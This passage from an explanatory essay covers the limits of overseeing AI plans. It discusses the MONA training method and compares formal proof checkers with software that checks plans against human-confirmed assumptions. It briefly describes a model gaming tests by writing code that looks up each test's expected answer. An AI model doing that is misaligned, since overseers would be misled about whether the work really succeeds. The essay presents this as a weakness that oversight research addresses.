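MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that looks up the expected answer to each test. A whole plan delivered at once, like the four steps for the vaccine, might count as one step, so the overseer would still have to judge it. Developers would need to break the work into pieces small enough for people to evaluate. Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They developed it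 for much more capable ones.

The overseers in these experiments were other language models or a formula, so it is unclear how well people would do the job. Even if an overseer would have approved a plan's steps during training, the operator might not understand the plan. The clinic's manager may never have met the overseer or heard about the power cut. The method could make an explanation more likely to exist, but somebody would still have to give it to the manager.

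### Why a plan is not like a proof

Mathematics offers the best example of justified trust without understanding. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program then checks each step. If the checker is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if the proof runs to a million lines and nobody knows why it works. This holds whether the author was a careful mathematician or a model trained to get high scores.

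People still have to understand the theorem's statement, because a checker can't determine whether it is the one they wanted. This is already a problem for plans. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people had trouble telling whether a formal set of rules guaranteed a win, even when the rules were short.

Software can check part of a plan in the same way, by going through its causal links and threats as McAllester and Rosenblitt's algorithm does. An independent program could do this for a plan with thousands of steps without anyone having to read them. But it would only guarantee that the plan works if the program's description of the world is correct. For example, it would show that if the van is at the depot, the power is off from 10:30 and the generator has enough fuel, the refrigerator will be running at noon.

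No checker can prove those conditions from the description alone, because they are facts about a car park, a cable and a fuel tank. Unlike the axioms a mathematician chooses, they can also change while the plan is being carried out. For example, the electricity company can reschedule the power cut while the van is on the road.

This suggests that software could check the reasoning while people check the assumptions. In the vaccine plan, the manager would confirm a few facts instead of comparing steps and links up to 24 times. The manager would understand much less than the whole plan but would still know what to watch for during the morning.

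A checker would not deal with assumptions that nobody has written down. It could have caught the wrong sensor in the Air Force's July trial only if someone had given it a rule about which sensors work in which weather. Without that rule, it would have approved the plan, and the only safeguard would have been a battle manager who knew how clouds affect sensors.
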